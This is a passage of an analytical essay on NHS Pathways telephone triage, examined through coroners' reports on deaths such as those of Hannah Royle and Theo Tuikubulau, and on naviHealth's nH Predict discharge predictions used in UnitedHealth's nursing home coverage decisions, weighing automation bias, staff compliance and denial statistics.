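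Naming the software might change little by itself, since participants in Landrum's experiment were only slightly less willing to recommend an AI's advice than a nurse's. But they had no chance to speak to someone who could change the advice.

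## What happens when a scripted system triages a medical call?

People in England ring 999 in an emergency, and NHS 111 when they need medical help soon but are not sure they need an ambulance. Call handlers on 111 work through NHS Pathways, decision support software in use since 2005. All 111 services and more than half of the country's 999 services use it, and it supports over 2.5 million assessments a month by telephone, online and in person, according to NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026).

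That document is a letter to a coroner, an official who investigates sudden or unexplained deaths. A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever could reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. These reports and replies describe in detail how scripted triage can go wrong.

### From the first question to the disposition

The person who answers the call needs no clinical qualification. Pope, Halford and colleagues (2013), in *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care*, observed call handlers who had received 12 days' training on scripted triage software. NHS Pathways users must update their training every 12 weeks.

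The call handler first checks for immediate danger. NHS Digital's *How it works* lists opening questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and about a few conditions that callers tend to identify correctly, such as a heart attack. If an answer is serious enough, the handler sends an ambulance and asks nothing more.

Otherwise the software displays a picture of a body, and the handler selects the caller's main or worst symptom. This opens a pathway, such as abdominal pain, which covers the most dangerous possibilities first and uses each answer to determine the next question. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the questions continue until the answers fail to rule something out safely. The software does not diagnose the patient, but the point where the questions stop determines the disposition, meaning the kind of care the patient needs and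 how soon.

The choice of main symptom decides which questions the handler will see. *Christine Clegg* (Robinson, 2026) describes a call about a 79-year-old care home resident with dementia who had fallen and was bleeding from the head. The care worker told 111 that the resident had "put herself on the floor" and had a "bump". The handler therefore used the pathway for scratches, grazes and minor wounds, which ended in first-aid advice. The head injury pathway would have led to a clinician even if the answer to every question had been no. Clegg died of bleeding around the brain. Robinson proposed excluding all injuries above the neck from the minor wounds pathway, which would protect patients even when a caller plays down a fall.

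A call handler can also leave the script and transfer the caller to a clinician, a step known as Early Exit. In a letter about another death, NHS Digital (2021), which then ran the software, said handlers should do this with any "complex call", one that takes them to the limits of their knowledge. These include calls from people who cannot name a main symptom or who mention a medical history. Clinicians must be available at all hours and can take over the call. The software's instructions for use, in NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, tell clinicians not to rely solely on its output.

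If the daughter worried about her father's ankles rang 111 and mentioned his heart failure, her call would count as complex. If she didn't mention it, the handler might never ask. NHS Digital says routine questions about medical history could delay discovering a life-threatening symptom, and that people without clinical training could not safely interpret the answers. Some pathways do ask about relevant conditions, such as heart disease when a caller has chest pain.

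When the triage outcome is an ambulance, the software also assigns a category. Category 1 is the most urgent, and category 2 has a response target of 18 minutes. NHS England (2026) explained to another coroner that ambulance control rooms must have clinicians review calls in categories 3 and 4. Calls in categories 1 and 2 skip this review because a second assessment would take time.

### What a call handler may reword

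Alexander Davidson was 17 when he developed abdominal pain in January 2018. The 111 service assessed him by telephone four times before a hospital found an infected complication of gallstone pancreatitis, from which he died. Bower (2019), in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, wrote that Davidson had struggled with the medical terms and that handlers were not allowed to depart from the prescribed wording. She doubted that patients understood a question about vomit resembling "coffee grounds".

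NHS Digital's *Inquest into the death of Alexander James Davidson* (2019) contradicts her account of the rule. Handlers may rephrase a question if they keep its clinical meaning, and notes under each question suggest other ways to ask it. They can also transfer a child who cannot answer. Auditors check monthly whether handlers phrase questions so that callers understand them.

The written standards support NHS Digital, and Pope's team also found that handlers had some flexibility in how they put the questions, so Davidson's handlers were probably not barred from rewording them. But someone without clinical training may find it hard to tell a harmless paraphrase from one that changes the meaning, and reading the script word for word is safer when calls are audited. Neither document establishes whether the handlers thought they had to keep to the wording or failed to notice his confusion. Better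 wording might not have saved him, since medical evidence indicated that he was unlikely to survive even with treatment.

NHS Digital kept the phrase "coffee grounds" because the texture helps to identify blood that has been in the stomach. Without the phrase, handlers might send people to hospital for vomiting cola or Guinness. The explanatory note also mentions soil, but this would help only if the handler read it out.

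Instructions to callers are harder for a handler to change. When Karl Bolam rang for an ambulance in August 2018, the closing script included an instruction not to ring anyone else in case the service needed to call back. The coroner at his inquest wanted the script to encourage callers to have somebody with them. NHS Digital's *Inquest into the death of Karl James Bolam* (2021) reports that an ambulance service had requested a similar change in February 2019. Representatives of the 999 services discussed it that July but could not agree on an instruction to call someone. They feared blocked lines, longer calls and relatives ringing 999 again after they arrived.

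In January 2020, handlers began using the agreed new wording, which told callers to contact anyone they needed to straight away and then keep the line free. A handler who disagreed with the old instruction in 2018 would have had to disobey it or wait for a national revision. Bolam's handler may therefore have followed the instruction because it was required, though there is no evidence that the handler disagreed with it.

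### Sebastian Hibberd

On 12 October 2015, Russell Hibberd rang 111 about his six-year-old son, Sebastian, who was confused and had stomach pain, green vomit, and cold hands and feet. The first call was at about 8:45am, but nobody treated the illness as life-threatening until another call at 1:54pm. Sebastian had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, and he died that day. ITV News' *More children could die, coroner warns, as he demands NHS 111 changes* (2019) quotes the coroner, Ian Arrow, who thought treatment after the first call might have saved Sebastian.

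The software did not prompt the call handlers about two of the warning signs. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths Sebastian Hibberd* (2019), it had no question about cold hands and feet for children over five. Its question about green vomit appeared only for a child who had been in severe pain for more than four hours, so it would not have appeared in Sebastian's case. The handlers most likely relied on the system's prompts, which would make this an omission error. They could still have passed an unusual case to a clinician, and Arrow criticised the lack of any review of how well staff were supported in doing so.

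NHS Digital replied, according to the GP magazine Pulse, that it had lowered the threshold for emergency treatment from green vomit with severe pain to green vomit with moderate pain, and had introduced posters and training on complex calls. It denied that the pathways were deficient and said it had seen no sign in its data that they were missing children with green vomit. One death is not enough to show that a threshold is wrong for children in general, but call data can reveal missed children only if someone follows up the children whose calls never reached the question. NHS Digital did not say in the quoted reply whether anyone had done this.

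Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report Myla Deviren* (2019), about a child who died of an untreated twisted bowel, warned that small children cannot describe their symptoms in a way that suits prescribed questions. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Esma Guzel Prevention of future deaths report* (2022), the coroner wrote that careful questioning about the five-year-old's vomit would have shown that she needed to go to hospital urgently. Instead, the 111 algorithm led to her father driving her to an out-of-hours GP service.

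### Hannah Royle

Hannah Royle was 16 and autistic, had a severe learning disability and could not speak. On 20 June 2020 she was vomiting, and her father rang 111 at 3:15pm. He was told to expect a call from a primary care doctor within 12 hours. Her mother rang at about 6pm and said that Hannah could not keep fluids down, had an abdomen "tight as a drum" and might have a blockage.

The second handler worked through the abdominal pain pathway and recorded "not sure" for three answers. He consulted a clinical adviser, who told him to ask more questions, and he then asked Hannah's mother to take her to the emergency department. Hannah's heart stopped on the way. Her stomach had twisted, and she died of the resulting brain injury.

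In *Hannah Royle Prevention of future deaths report*, Henderson (2021) found both calls "significantly non-compliant". The handlers had not completed the algorithm correctly, allowed for Hannah's disabilities or recognised the case as complex. The NHS bodies agreed that both calls should have gone to a clinician. The handlers therefore used the system wrongly and missed a rule that would have passed the decision to a clinician.

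But the second handler did seek help. Henderson called the adviser's skill and expertise "wholly inadequate" for the post and found her assessment too weak. In *Hannah Royle deceased*, South East Coast Ambulance Service (2021) replied that it required advisers to have at least two years' experience, but not in any particular field, because the calls were so varied. It said it had added complex calls to the skills new handlers must demonstrate and planned training on learning disability.

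The ambulance service also wrote that NHS Pathways was designed for a symptom in an "otherwise well, non-complex patient". Many people ring about a frail parent or a disabled child who does not fit that description. The patient's safety then depends on the handler recognising that the questions are unsuitable, even though the handler may still be able to click an answer to every one.

NHS Digital left the abdominal pain pathway unchanged after a review with two medical royal colleges found its questions about bowel obstruction adequate. Henderson's finding of misuse is compatible with that review, but she also thought the pathway could not distinguish well enough between the many possible causes of abdominal pain. She objected to the handlers' job title, "health advisor", because it implied professional expertise. Hannah's parents had deferred to what they took to be a more expert judgement,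 and said they would have rung 999 if they had known how the service worked.

### Theo Tuikubulau and the two triage systems

Some 999 services use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which competes with NHS Pathways. Devon's 999 service used MPDS, while its 111 service used NHS Pathways. Theo Tuikubulau's mother rang both in July 2022, in the days before the three-year-old died of sepsis. She described lips that had turned "a little blue" and a child fighting for every breath. Wiltshire wrote in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, dated 6 January 2026, that this information led to category 1 under MPDS and category 2 under NHS Pathways.

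In September 2025, NHS England admitted that there was a difference between the two systems and promised to review it. In March 2026, NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) concluded that neither system needed to change and that both would have put a child like Theo in category 1. Wiltshire asked how both could have done so, since the inquest had heard that they triaged Theo correctly but reached different categories.

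NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) answered that a child under five who is drifting in and out of consciousness should count as unconscious. Test calls for such a child produced category 1 in both systems. But the correspondence still shows differences when the child is conscious:

| Report about a child under five | MPDS | NHS Pathways |
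|---|---|---|
| In and out of consciousness and fighting for breath | Category 1 | Category 1, if the handler records the child as unconscious |
| Conscious and fighting for breath | Category 1 | Category 1 or 2, depending on a few more questions |
| Turning blue | Category 1 if the caller mentions it at the start; category 2 if it emerges later | Not enough for category 1 on its own |

The test calls therefore do not fully answer Wiltshire's concern. NHS England argues that the threshold should stay because sending a category 1 ambulance to every patient with any blueness would delay help for the sickest. That is reasonable given the limited number of ambulances, but MPDS services already give category 1 to callers who mention the colour early.

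The inquest evidence points to the software's design rather than a handler's mistake. But NHS England's later account suggests that Theo would have been in category 1 if the handler had recorded his consciousness correctly, which would mean the handler misused the software. It is unclear from the letters what the 111 handlers heard about his consciousness. NHS England promised to advise services by the end of June 2026 that a handler who is unsure about a small child's consciousness must have immediate support.

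A similar mismatch had come to light earlier, when Shanté Turay-Thomas died in 2018 after a severe allergic reaction. NHS Pathways had placed the reaction in category 2, but a direct 999 call would have placed it in category 1. NHS Digital's *Inquest into the death of Shanté Andreé Marie Turay-Thomas* (2020) says the category changed nationally in October 2019, and that NHS England was responsible for aligning the two systems.

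### Drew Greaves-Pimblett

The most recent case of clear misuse was a 999 call. On 22 March 2025, someone found Drew Greaves-Pimblett, a 26-year-old with epilepsy, unresponsive on his bathroom floor. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Drew Greaves Pimblett Prevention of Future Deaths Report*, gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:11 | The caller reports that he is not breathing |
| 14:12 | The service allocates a category 1 ambulance |
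| 14:15 | The caller says he is cold, with grey lips, face and nails |
| 14:16 | The handler, having decided that he has not "just died", stands the ambulance down |
| 14:43 | Police arrive, and an officer finds him still warm and starts CPR |
| 14:46 | An ambulance crew pronounces him dead |

The handler had not asked how cold or stiff he was, how the caller knew he wasn't breathing, or whether anyone could help turn him over. The ambulance service's own review found that the handler should have asked more before standing the ambulance down. Nobody can know whether CPR would have helped, and Bhardwaj called any conclusion about a different outcome "pure speculation".

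Bhardwaj saw a gap in the national guidance and suggested more help with questions about breathing, body temperature and finding a pulse. NHS England replied that the software already advised handlers how to check breathing, and that looking for a pulse could waste time because laypeople find it difficult. It said the likely route would have led to CPR instructions even for an unexpected death. It could not tell from the limited information whether the handler should have chosen the separate option for a body that is stone cold or stiff.

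This handler seems to have put too much trust in their own conclusion, rather than in the software. A tighter script might have prevented the mistake. Under MPDS, the handler continues CPR instructions unless the caller volunteers one of a fixed set of signs of death, and must then ask a further question to confirm it. In its letter, NHS England describes the freedom to probe as a fundamental difference between NHS Pathways and fixed scripts. That freedom would have helped Davidson, but it did not help here because the handler did not ask enough questions.

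A script can also end while the caller still needs help. *Hollie Loraine* (Place, 2026) describes a 111 call from a 27-year-old woman who said she was about to end her life. The handler followed NHS Pathways, arranged an ambulance and then offered to end the call, and the woman hung up after nine minutes. She did not answer when a clinician rang back, and the crew could not revive her. The software gave no guidance on whether to stay on the line. Nothing in Place's report suggests that the handler misused the software or that a rule forbade a longer call.

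### Eleven reports and 16 million calls

In 2019 the health service magazine HSJ counted 11 prevention of future deaths reports since 2015 that raised concerns about NHS Pathways (*Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software*). NHS England responded that 111 handled over 16 million calls a year and that such incidents were "extremely rare" (Lovell, *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls*). At that volume, 11 reports over four and a half years would be about one for every 6 or 7 million calls.

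Reports of this kind are a poor measure of how often errors occur, because a mistake leads to a report only if the patient dies, a coroner investigates, and the coroner both connects the death with the call and sees a continuing risk. If one call in 10,000 contained a serious triage error, there would be about 1,600 such errors a year and over 7,000 in the period, and 11 reports would represent about 0.15% of them. These figures are invented, but they show that 11 reports are compatible with a much higher error rate than one in several million.

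Audits might come closer to the true rate. *Safety implications of remote assessments for suspected COVID-19* cites an independent audit in which 60% of 111 calls about suspected COVID-19 failed the criteria for "safe". That figure cannot be applied to all calls either, because the audit began after staff had raised concerns and covered an unusual period. An unsafe call does not necessarily harm anyone. Auditors can also miss errors. The first audit of the Turay-Thomas call found a problem with the address but missed how badly the rest of the call had gone.

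Coroners' findings are also limited because coroners look back from a death, when the symptom that mattered is obvious, and have no reason to examine ambulances sent needlessly. They do not always hear from the people who run the software. NHS Digital did not know about the Bolam inquest, and Wiltshire had to write to both system providers after hers. Bower's apparent mistake about rewording shows why the official replies matter, although the people who write them have an interest in defending the system.

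None of the reports on Davidson, Royle, Theo and Greaves-Pimblett records what the call handlers thought of the dispositions. The reports are therefore more useful for identifying misuse and missing questions than for telling whether call handlers believed a disposition or followed it because they had to. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lisa Taylor-Penny*, a 2026 report on a police policy, comes closer to showing staff who are not free to act. The coroner feared that the policy gave call handlers too little scope to refer a call to a senior colleague for professional judgement.

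### What call handlers think of the software

Pope and colleagues spent 491 hours watching staff use one triage system at a 999 service, an out-of-hours GP service and a new urgent care line between 2008 and 2010, and interviewed 64 people. Trust in the system was high at the 999 service. One handler said that many clinicians and others had contributed to it and called it "a very safe system to use, used correctly". Managers had also made its use compulsory. Because handlers like these both believe the software and have to follow it, we cannot tell from their compliance alone which matters more.

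The study observed handlers at work but did not test their decisions, so it cannot show whether the trust was deserved. It also predates most of the cases above, and later handlers may feel differently.

NHS Digital has given mixed messages about whether call handlers should use judgement. In its letter about Turay-Thomas, it wrote that it would not be safe to require non-clinical handlers "to exercise knowledge or judgment" unprompted by the system, referring to medical advice such as how to use an adrenaline injector. In its December 2021 letter about Royle, it relied on handlers to recognise when a call exceeded their knowledge. The two positions are compatible, because a person can recognise the limits of their knowledge without knowing the answer, but doing so still requires judgement. The first handler in Royle's case did not make that judgement, even though Royle's parents had provided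 enough information.

### The case for a script

Before the 999 service in Pope's study adopted the software, its handlers took a name and address and usually sent an ambulance. A script that starts with questions about consciousness and breathing clearly sorts calls better than that. Someone with 12 days' training could not safely improvise the order of these questions, and a nurse may not be free to answer every call.

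A script lets the NHS correct a mistake everywhere at once, without relying on each handler to remember a training session. In January 2020, after the Turay-Thomas inquest had heard that a handler failed to ask to speak to the patient, the script began requiring every handler to ask whether they could speak to the patient.

The people who set a triage script's thresholds can weigh one caller's needs against another's, which a handler talking to one distressed caller cannot do. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways designing with clinical equity* gives the example of COVID-19 patients who measured their blood oxygen at home. A reading of 92% or less led to a category 2 ambulance, while 93% or 94% led to more questions, because sending too many ambulances would have taken help from other callers and sending too few would have harmed these patients.

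Replacing call handlers with clinicians would not remove error or inconsistency. *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007) starts from the observation that telephone nurses using the same software made different decisions. This variation can mean that nurses are correcting the software where it is wrong, or that some are making mistakes. To find out which, researchers would have to put the same callers through both kinds of triage and record what they turned out to need. Royle's case shows only that access to a clinician is not enough when the clinician gives poor advice and leaves the handler in charge.

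The case for scripts is weakest for patients whose history changes what a symptom means. In August 2026, NHS England (2026) declined a request to add previous brain surgery to the prompts that help handlers choose a pathway. It argued that a symptom-based system could not have a separate route for every operation and condition. That is true, but patients who have had brain surgery must then rely on the caller to mention it and the handler to recognise that the call is complex.

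## How did a prediction of recovery time become a cut-off for nursing home care?

The dispute over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home, is about how their care ends.

Older Americans who leave hospital unable to walk or dress may need weeks of therapy and nursing in a skilled nursing facility. Traditional Medicare, the government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, typically pays for up to 100 days of this care after a three-day hospital stay. More than half of Medicare's members have instead joined Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount per member. The insurer keeps more of that money if the patient goes home sooner.

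Shorter stays can be good for patients. For decades, nursing homes had made good profits by keeping people as long as possible, but most patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. The company naviHealth offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and share the savings with their insurers. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary UnitedHealthcare is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) used internal documents and interviews with staff to show how naviHealth used its predictions.

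### From a questionnaire to a discharge date

A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers questions about what the patient can do, such as how much trouble they have eating with a spoon and whether they can read and understand a newspaper. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and produces a six-page report, which includes the hours of therapy the patient will need, the expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

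One case manager did this for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The software predicted 17 days. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it had predicted 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. According to her medical notes, she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars.

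The predicted stay is based on an average, so many similar patients will have stayed longer. If past stays were spread evenly around 17 days, ending payment on day 17 would be too early for about half of these patients, even though the prediction was accurate for the group.

Past stays are also a poor measure of what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay depends on family support, whether the home is accessible and what people can afford. In the data, someone who left on day 12 because their money ran out looks the same as someone who recovered in 12 days. Nursing homes that kept patients too long would have caused the opposite error by lengthening the predictions. NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy when STAT investigated, so outsiders could not tell which error was larger.

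### A guide with a 1% target

According to its internal documents, NaviHealth required case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company told STAT that staff used the tool "as a guide" to the help a patient might need, and did not use it to decide coverage.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could use 103 days under the 2022 target and 101 under the 2023 target. In 2023, one patient could stay five days longer than predicted if the other nine used a total of four days fewer than predicted.

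One difficult case could upset this balance. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. If that patient was one of the ten and stayed for the full treatment, the other nine would have to leave a combined 15 days early.

Real caseloads were larger, but the allowance was still small. The case manager who entered the details of the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients. At 17 days each, their stays would total 459 days, and 1% of that is about four and a half days. A former case manager said that winning an appeal gained a patient three or four days, so two successful appeals could use up the allowance for all 27. This may be why supervisors counted each case manager's appeals. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked for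 naviHealth, said her supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high."

The 2023 target also included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If a patient with a 17-day prediction went back to hospital on day 3, the 14 unused days would offset other people's longer stays. The measure therefore counted a relapse in the same way as a quick recovery, though naviHealth's staff may not have intended this.

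### What staff had to say

A training document told case managers to discuss the algorithm's predictions twice with patients and their clinicians. Case managers had to give the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that patients would not be "surprised" by a later refusal to pay. The second conversation came 24 to 48 hours before the refusal. Staff logged every conversation, and managers audited the logs.

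Early notice can help a family, because fitting a ramp or finding a home carer takes time. But it also gives them a date before anyone knows how the recovery is going. A daughter who has heard "17 days" since the first visit may feel that a 20th day would be a favor, although Medicare's rules contain no 17-day limit.

Another training document, updated soon after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, gave staff replies to objections from nursing homes. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the prediction came from a comparison with similar patients nationwide, adjusted for severity. The suggested follow-up was "Why would this patient be any different?"

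NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question can do that, since a nurse might answer that the patient lives alone up two flights of stairs. But it assumes the average is correct unless the nurse proves otherwise. A nurse who knew how the prediction worked could reply that many similar patients had also stayed longer than average, so this patient need not differ from them.

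The same document had a more defensible reply about feeding tubes. Case managers were to point out that a tube counts as skilled care only if it supplies at least 26% of the patient's daily calories. That test comes from Medicare's coverage rules, and the nursing home can check it against the patient's chart, which it can't do with a prediction based on a private database.

Other staff took calls from hospitals and nursing homes requesting approval for care. *Refusal of Recovery*, a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, quotes naviHealth's April 2022 instruction to these staff: "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers to the questions" (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024)).

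Such a rule has a reasonable purpose, because if staff told callers which answers led to approval, some would give those answers even when they were false. But a hospital worker who doesn't know that a detail matters may leave it out, and the patient may then be refused care that Medicare covers. Staff could avoid both problems by explaining what a question means without revealing which answer leads to approval. An employee who read "Do NOT guide providers" might reasonably think this was forbidden too.

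### Gary Bent's calls and appeals

Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, went to a nursing facility in Connecticut in 2022 after surgery to remove a cancerous lesion from his brain. His doctors said he would need eight weeks of rehabilitation. According to his wife, Gloria, naviHealth called her before the facility's clinical staff had evaluated him and gave a discharge date of 4 July, about halfway through the eight weeks.

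She had never heard of naviHealth, because the couple's policy was with UnitedHealthcare. The caller told her to arrange long-term care for him by 4 July or, if she wanted to look after him herself, to consider moving within three weeks, because their home was not suitable for a wheelchair. The caller did not explain the date or mention an algorithm. Two more calls followed, each with a different date.

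NaviHealth let the 4 July date pass, but on 23 July it began refusing to pay. By then Gary Bent was moving more and taking part in physical therapy, though his wife did not think he was ready to leave. She appealed to an outside contractor that settles such disputes for Medicare, and won. She won again after a second refusal. A third refusal came a few days later, and she lost that appeal.

He arrived home with a fever and pain in his head and neck. The next morning his family struggled to wake him, and he did not recognise his wife. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis, and died the following March, aged 82.

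This is mainly Gloria Bent's account, which she also gave under oath to the Senate subcommittee. NaviHealth declined to discuss the case without a privacy waiver, but said its policy is to run the algorithm after the facility has evaluated the patient. Nobody can tell from her account whether a longer stay would have prevented the meningitis, though nurses might have noticed the fever before he left. The first cut-off date also turned out to be negotiable, but having to win again every few days wore the family down.

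A former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, which allowed naviHealth to restart its review. She estimated that another refusal followed "99.9% of the time". That is an impression rather than a count, but it fits the account of Michelle Freed, whose mother received care in California. Freed told STAT that she came to expect a refusal every Thursday.

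### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth and naviHealth have rejected most of these criticisms:

| Criticism | Company's reply |
|---|---|
| The algorithm decides coverage | It is a guide. Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan determine coverage |
| Targets encourage staff to deny care | This is false. Medical directors make the adverse decisions, and do not base them on a tool or a performance goal |
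| Staff are punished for missing the 1% target | The target uses company-wide data and is one of several measures. Supervisors look into the reasons for a miss, but do not apply the target to an individual patient or judge an employee on it alone |
| Physicians do not read the case notes | The company was unaware of this complaint, and trains physicians to read everything |
| Patients who win appeals get new refusals | Something that had kept the patient from leaving may have been resolved, or the company may disagree with Medicare's contractor |
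| Staff ask patients to justify their appeals | The company wants to find unresolved problems and improve its service, not to intimidate anyone |
| Patients never see the algorithm's report | Staff routinely share its findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself |

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in federal court, gives more detail. Case managers, called care coordinators in the memorandum, are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether Medicare covers a service, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's records individually. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators, 1,500 of whom deal with patients already in a facility, and about 122 medical directors.

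Most of these replies concern who makes the final decision, and they could be true even if the target affected the result. If each extra day makes a case manager's performance figures worse, the case manager has a reason to send the case to a medical director instead of approving more days, even when allowed to approve them. The patient's protection then depends on how independently the medical director judges the case.

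The evidence is mixed on whether the tool plays a part in coverage decisions. In 2019, two days before Frances Walter's insurer refused to pay, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool plays no part, although UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth. In 2021, a supervisor responded to complaints about one physician by telling staff that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". That remark is weak evidence about the other medical directors.

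### Staff who disagreed

In 2021, naviHealth employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that physicians were overruling their recommendations to keep very ill patients in rehabilitation. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics when the algorithm indicated they could go home. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, so the employees had a strong case.

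Former case managers gave STAT other examples. The algorithm allotted 20 days to a woman paralysed on one side by a stroke, although the average for severely impaired stroke patients is nearly twice that. It allotted 16 days to a legally blind 78-year-old man with a failing heart and kidneys, who then fell in the nursing home. A former medical reviewer said the work had become a matter of following the algorithms and "basically not using your clinical judgment".

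Several former employees nevertheless thought the software was useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. They objected to managers treating its forecast as a deadline. One supported using the algorithm because it helped patients get home sooner, but said managers "definitely wanted you to be conscious of the predicted discharge date".

Case managers, then, seem largely to have complied because they had to. They could see reasons to keep a patient longer, but a written target made it risky to act on them. When Freed pressed a case manager about her mother's treatment, the case manager replied, "You have to stay in your lane or else."

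There is better evidence that naviHealth compelled its case managers to follow the predicted dates than that the case managers disagreed with them. The target appears in naviHealth's own papers, but STAT interviewed only a handful of current and former employees, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Nobody knows what share of naviHealth's case managers thought the predicted dates were wrong. Lynch's dismissal is also imperfect evidence of how strongly naviHealth enforced the target, because she said the company fired her for filing documents late as well as for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay.

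Disagreement with the software's prediction did not always mean the prediction was wrong. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. The director of rehabilitation was appalled, but Lynch said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay.

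The medical directors' reasons for deferring are less clear. A physician who approved the predicted date might have believed it, had too many cases to check, or been under similar pressure. Only the first would clearly be automation bias, and the published evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Did nH Predict cause the rise in denials?

UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. These figures count requests for prior authorization, which a patient needs before entering a facility. If UnitedHealthcare approved a nursing home stay and stopped paying on day 17, the figures would still count an approval. Critics often cite them as evidence against nH Predict, but they don't measure how often UnitedHealthcare stopped paying during a stay.

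They also combine skilled nursing facilities with rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the sickest patients. NaviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital, according to a sworn declaration that the court accepted in its *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Yet UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, so an insurer can evidently turn down most requests without this algorithm.

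The figures for skilled nursing facilities are more relevant. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of those requests in 2022, nine times its rate in 2019, which must therefore have been about 1.4%. NaviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and two employees told STAT that staff had used the algorithm to screen requests for admission. The timing is suspicious, but other things changed as well:

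- In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested another automated model, which sped up reviews and increased denials. Minutes of a company meeting credited it with finding evidence that the first review had missed.
- In April 2021, a company committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization", which cut the average review by six to ten minutes.
- NaviHealth staff could not approve most requests from people who lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to pass them to physicians, who almost always said no, according to one current and one former employee. The company replied that these were complex cases that needed a physician.

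The last of these is a fixed rule that needs no prediction. NaviHealth dropped it in November 2023. One employee told STAT that the change surprised staff, who had felt constrained and could suddenly approve care.

The same employee said that staff had stopped using nH Predict to screen requests in the summer of 2023. If the algorithm or the rule had mainly caused the high denial rate, the rate should have fallen afterwards. But in June 2024 it was 12.9%, slightly higher than in 2022, according to a letter to the insurer from senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because the figure covers one month and physicians may have kept their old habits.

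CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, also introduced AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, in April 2021. It soon projected savings of more than $77 million over three years, yet its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable. An algorithm can therefore save an insurer a great deal of money without raising its denial rate. To measure the effect of nH Predict, researchers would need each patient's predicted and actual length of stay, and what happened to the patient afterwards. UnitedHealth has not published these data.

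### What the 90% figure measures

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the complaint calculated this rate as the share of denials reversed among those that patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

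On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. The other 99,800 denials might be right or wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make 90% too high for denials in general. But some patients are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can, so some wrong denials must also go unchallenged.

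More recent figures come from the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, who examined requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together the results, from which the last column follows:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
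|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

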